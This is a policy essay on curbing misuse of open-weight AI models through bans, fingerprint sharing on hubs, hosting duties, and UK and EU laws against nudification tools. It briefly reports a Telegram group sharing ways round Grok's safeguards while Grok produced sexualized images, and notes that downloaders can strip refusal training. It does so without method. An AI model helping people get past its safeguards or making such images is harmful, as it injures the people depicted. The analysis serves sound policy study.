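GitHub's staff defended their 2024 rule as a way to keep harmful tools from a mass audience, which assumes that friction protects against casual misuse. The piracy blocks and Tornado Cash support this argument, while the booter seizures and the closure of MrDeepfakes count against it. In the latter two cases, users had a convenient alternative. Friction therefore seems to work best when most of the easy routes close at about the same time. That has not happened with fake nudes, because app stores still offer dozens of apps that can make them, and people who can't find an adapter can use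 those instead.

Others worry mainly about legitimate users. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, warned in April that a European ban on nudification tools could go further than intended, "particularly in the area of open-source AI". It argued that developers should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their systems, as long as they take suitable precautions and the systems don't explicitly facilitate nudified images.

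This burden depends on what a ban covers. Few people have an innocent reason to download an adapter that its maker advertises for pornography of a named actress. But most of the applications Lin and colleagues found that use altered language models seemed to have benign purposes. Banning those models would therefore disrupt a lot of harmless software, mainly affecting hobbyists and independent researchers who can't alter a model themselves. Still, the evidence doesn't show that bans *mostly* burden legitimate users. Showing that would require counting both the legitimate and the abusive users who gave up.

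### Harm from many users and harm from one

Part of the disagreement arises because these positions concern different kinds of harm. Suppose 100,000 people each make two fake nudes a year with some tool. If a ban halves the number of users and those who remain still make two each, the total falls from 200,000 images to 100,000. The ban has prevented half of the harm, even though 50,000 people still use the tool.

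Now suppose 10,000 people download a model that could help with a serious biological or cyber attack. Four of them intend to carry one out and have the skill to try, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

A ban then halves downloads to 5,000. If all four would-be attackers still find a copy, the risk remains 34 per cent. If two of them give up, the risk falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. We can't tell from the download count which case has occurred, because it is the same in both. The first is more likely, since friction tends to deter the least committed people first, and someone capable of a serious attack may also be able to alter a model without help.

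We also need to know what the attackers could do without the model. If each would still have an 8 per cent chance of success, the risk would be 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28 per cent, so even a perfect ban could reduce it only from 34 to 28 per cent. For this kind of harm, a test of how much a model helps a skilled person is more informative than any count of files or users.

Most cybercrime falls between these extremes. As with fake nudes, each attack does limited damage and the total grows with the number of attacks, but the attackers are more motivated than a teenager curious about an app. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them on its own. Developers originally built these frameworks to test defences.

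Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The agency attributed their low cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers provide unauthorised access to commercial models. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the frameworks, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

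This is good evidence that open models contribute to real attacks, but it doesn't show how much banning them would help. The agency gave no figures for the share of attacks that used an open model rather than resold access, and attackers who lost one could switch to the other. It also said that the weaknesses were not new, that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Fixing those weaknesses would stop an attack regardless of which model the attacker used.

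Removal might still reduce attacks if it made them more expensive, because an automated attack on a small company is worthwhile only when it costs very little. But the agency observed that "different tools come and go", which suggests that attackers would replace a banned framework, as some apparently replaced Cobalt Strike. For now, defenders can easily detect the frameworks because they are "noisy", and this advantage doesn't depend on controlling the software.

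### Matching files and closing large accounts

Hubs could share a list of digital fingerprints, like the one a reporter used to find Civitai's deleted models on Hugging Face. If one hub removed a model and added its fingerprint to the list, the other participating hubs could find and remove existing copies and block new uploads without anyone having to report them. This would make it harder for a file to stay available through copies on several hubs.

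Fingerprints suit image adapters better than language models, because compressed copies of a language model don't match the original's fingerprint. Hubs would have to rely on uploaders to name the original, and uploaders would soon stop doing so. A hub with no rules could also refuse to take part. One wrong entry in a shared list could remove a legitimate developer's work from every participating hub at once, so the list would need a quick appeal process.

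Acting against the largest redistributors avoids some of these problems. Because a few accounts publish so many of the compressed copies, a hub could affect thousands of files without searching for each one. The hub may not need to close the accounts, since an owner who publishes mainly harmless models might agree to stop compressing altered ones to keep the rest online.

The booter market is a reason for caution, because new sellers replaced the ones police closed. Opening an account on a hub is even easier than starting a booter, but a newcomer would need longer to rebuild a catalogue of thousands of models and a reputation for files that work.

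### Duties on hosted services

Many people misuse open-weight models through a website or an app, without ever downloading a model. Whoever runs the site or app can add a filter that applies to every customer immediately. Some face-swapping apps already block nude images, but hardly any of the popular Spaces on Hugging Face check for them.

According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), a British law passed in April requires companies to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint and prevent re-uploads. The United States also has a 48-hour deadline, but the European Union has not set a fixed one. The British government also plans to bring AI chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

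These duties work best on companies with something to lose. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found such material linked to 50 members, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. In another category, 22 members had their names and pictures on "gateway" pages that linked to nudification tools.

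Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strictest European duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues therefore want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also found 26 members whose names still appeared in search records for sites that had gone offline, in some cases after the authorities seized the domain. They recommend that search engines automatically remove every result for a seized domain. This would add friction with little effort, since the authorities have already decided which sites are illegal.

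Authorities can also close small sites. Ding and colleagues cite a June 2025 announcement by San Francisco's city attorney that legal action had shut down ten websites used to make such images. But the operators could reopen under new names, so these duties need continuous enforcement.

### Laws against making or supplying tools

Britain and the European Union now ban some of the tools themselves.

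| | UK: intimate images | UK: child abuse images | EU: both kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or supplying a tool | A crime | A crime | Banned if the provider puts it on the market or into service |
| Possessing a tool | Not covered | A crime | Not covered |
| Main defence or exception | The person took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use | The person had no reason to suspect what the tool was (supply or possession) | Tools meant for other purposes, with adequate safeguards |
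| Maximum penalty | 3 years in prison | 5 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| In force | 29 June 2026 | Not by July 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for generating fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover an adapter or a model file. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the accused made or supplied it for that use. An uploader therefore can't escape liability just by giving a file a vague name, though prosecutors would still have to show what it was for. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explain that the offence is meant to ban nudification tools. A separate offence covers people who create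 the images.

The Act also affects hosts. A website that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it didn't know a file was such a tool and removes it promptly once it knows. A model hub that leaves a file online after a detailed complaint could therefore be at legal risk. But hubs have little incentive to look for such files themselves, because their protection depends partly on not knowing about them.

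The stricter British offence, also in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers tools for making child sexual abuse images. According to a government factsheet on the Act, it targets AI models that people have optimised for this purpose, often to depict real children. Because the offence includes possession, it can apply to copies on private computers, which platform bans cannot reach, although police would still have to find those copies.

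The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans providers from offering an AI system whose intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It therefore applies to apps that never advertise the ability, which app stores have found hard to police.

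For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Loading a finished adapter can take a few clicks, whereas training one takes some skill and a suitable graphics card. If regulators consider both significant, the developer of a general image model faces little legal risk. If they consider neither significant, the developer may have to prevent misuse that depends on files other people made. The law applies to AI systems, and it is unclear whether a model file on its own always counts as one. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. The European Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

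The final text partly addresses AlgorithmWatch's concern. Safeguards need only be reasonable for the particular system, and what a provider must do after learning of misuse depends on how it released the system. The text gives open-source release as the example, which accounts for the fact that a developer can't recall a file. The ban on use is also narrow. It applies to "deployers", a term the EU's AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity, so other laws would have to cover a teenager at home.

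The EU ban also leaves out images that don't expose intimate parts. Some apps the Tech Transparency Project counted could only put women in bikinis, so they might remain legal in Europe. Researchers who use such audits to judge the ban will need to count those apps separately.

Of the 63 American state laws on fake intimate images that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly targeted technology companies rather than individual offenders. Of these five, Tennessee's law concerns what a tool was designed for, while Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the developer of a tool that people have used to make such images, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law against letting people use or download nudification software, but Ding and colleagues read it as not covering the underlying models.

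It is too early to measure the effects of any of these laws. The EU ban took effect only on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) lists the fines that companies now risk. The British offence is better suited to study. Researchers could compare visits to nudify sites from Britain with visits from similar countries without such an offence, starting well before June 2026. VPNs would blur the comparison because they can make British users appear to be elsewhere.

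### Measures before release

All of these measures try to control copies that already exist, but a developer can act before releasing the model. The European Union lists possible safeguards for an AI system, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. Only data cleaning and refusal training change the model itself. The others run alongside it, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. That person can also undo the refusal training.

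That leaves data cleaning, which means removing harmful material before training and has a serious limitation for images. Research that Ding and colleagues cite found that models could generate child sexual abuse images even after their developers had filtered the training data. One likely reason is that image models combine things they have learned separately, so a model trained on images of children and on nudity may not need an example of both together. An adapter can also restore what the developer removed.

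Filtering training data may work better against harms that require specialized knowledge. A model can learn someone's face from a few photographs, but restoring detailed technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens would require suitable documents and more training. A person with the expertise to choose those documents might need the model less. However, someone could still give the model the documents while using it. Filtering could also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

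Withholding the weights is the most complete measure, provided the developer keeps them secure. The LLaMA leak shows the risk of sharing them even with approved researchers. Keeping a model on the company's own servers is safer but doesn't prevent misuse. In the episode that led X to restrict Grok, the chatbot was producing more than 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to figures Ding and colleagues cite, and a Telegram group shared ways around its safeguards.

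X's first restriction left some routes open, but the company could have closed them, and others could press it to act. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over the images. The developer of an open-weight model can change only future versions, even if it wants to fix the problem.

Withholding a model also achieves less if a company's competitor releases one that is nearly as good. The delay can still be useful if it gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that the model would help attackers find. But withholding a model hurts people with good reasons to run one themselves, such as the Hugging Face staff who investigated the July 2026 break-in. That is hard to justify for a model whose main danger is more fake images while other image generators are freely available. It is easier to justify for a model that would make a few capable people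 much more likely to carry out a catastrophic attack, because deleting most of the copies later might not stop any of them.
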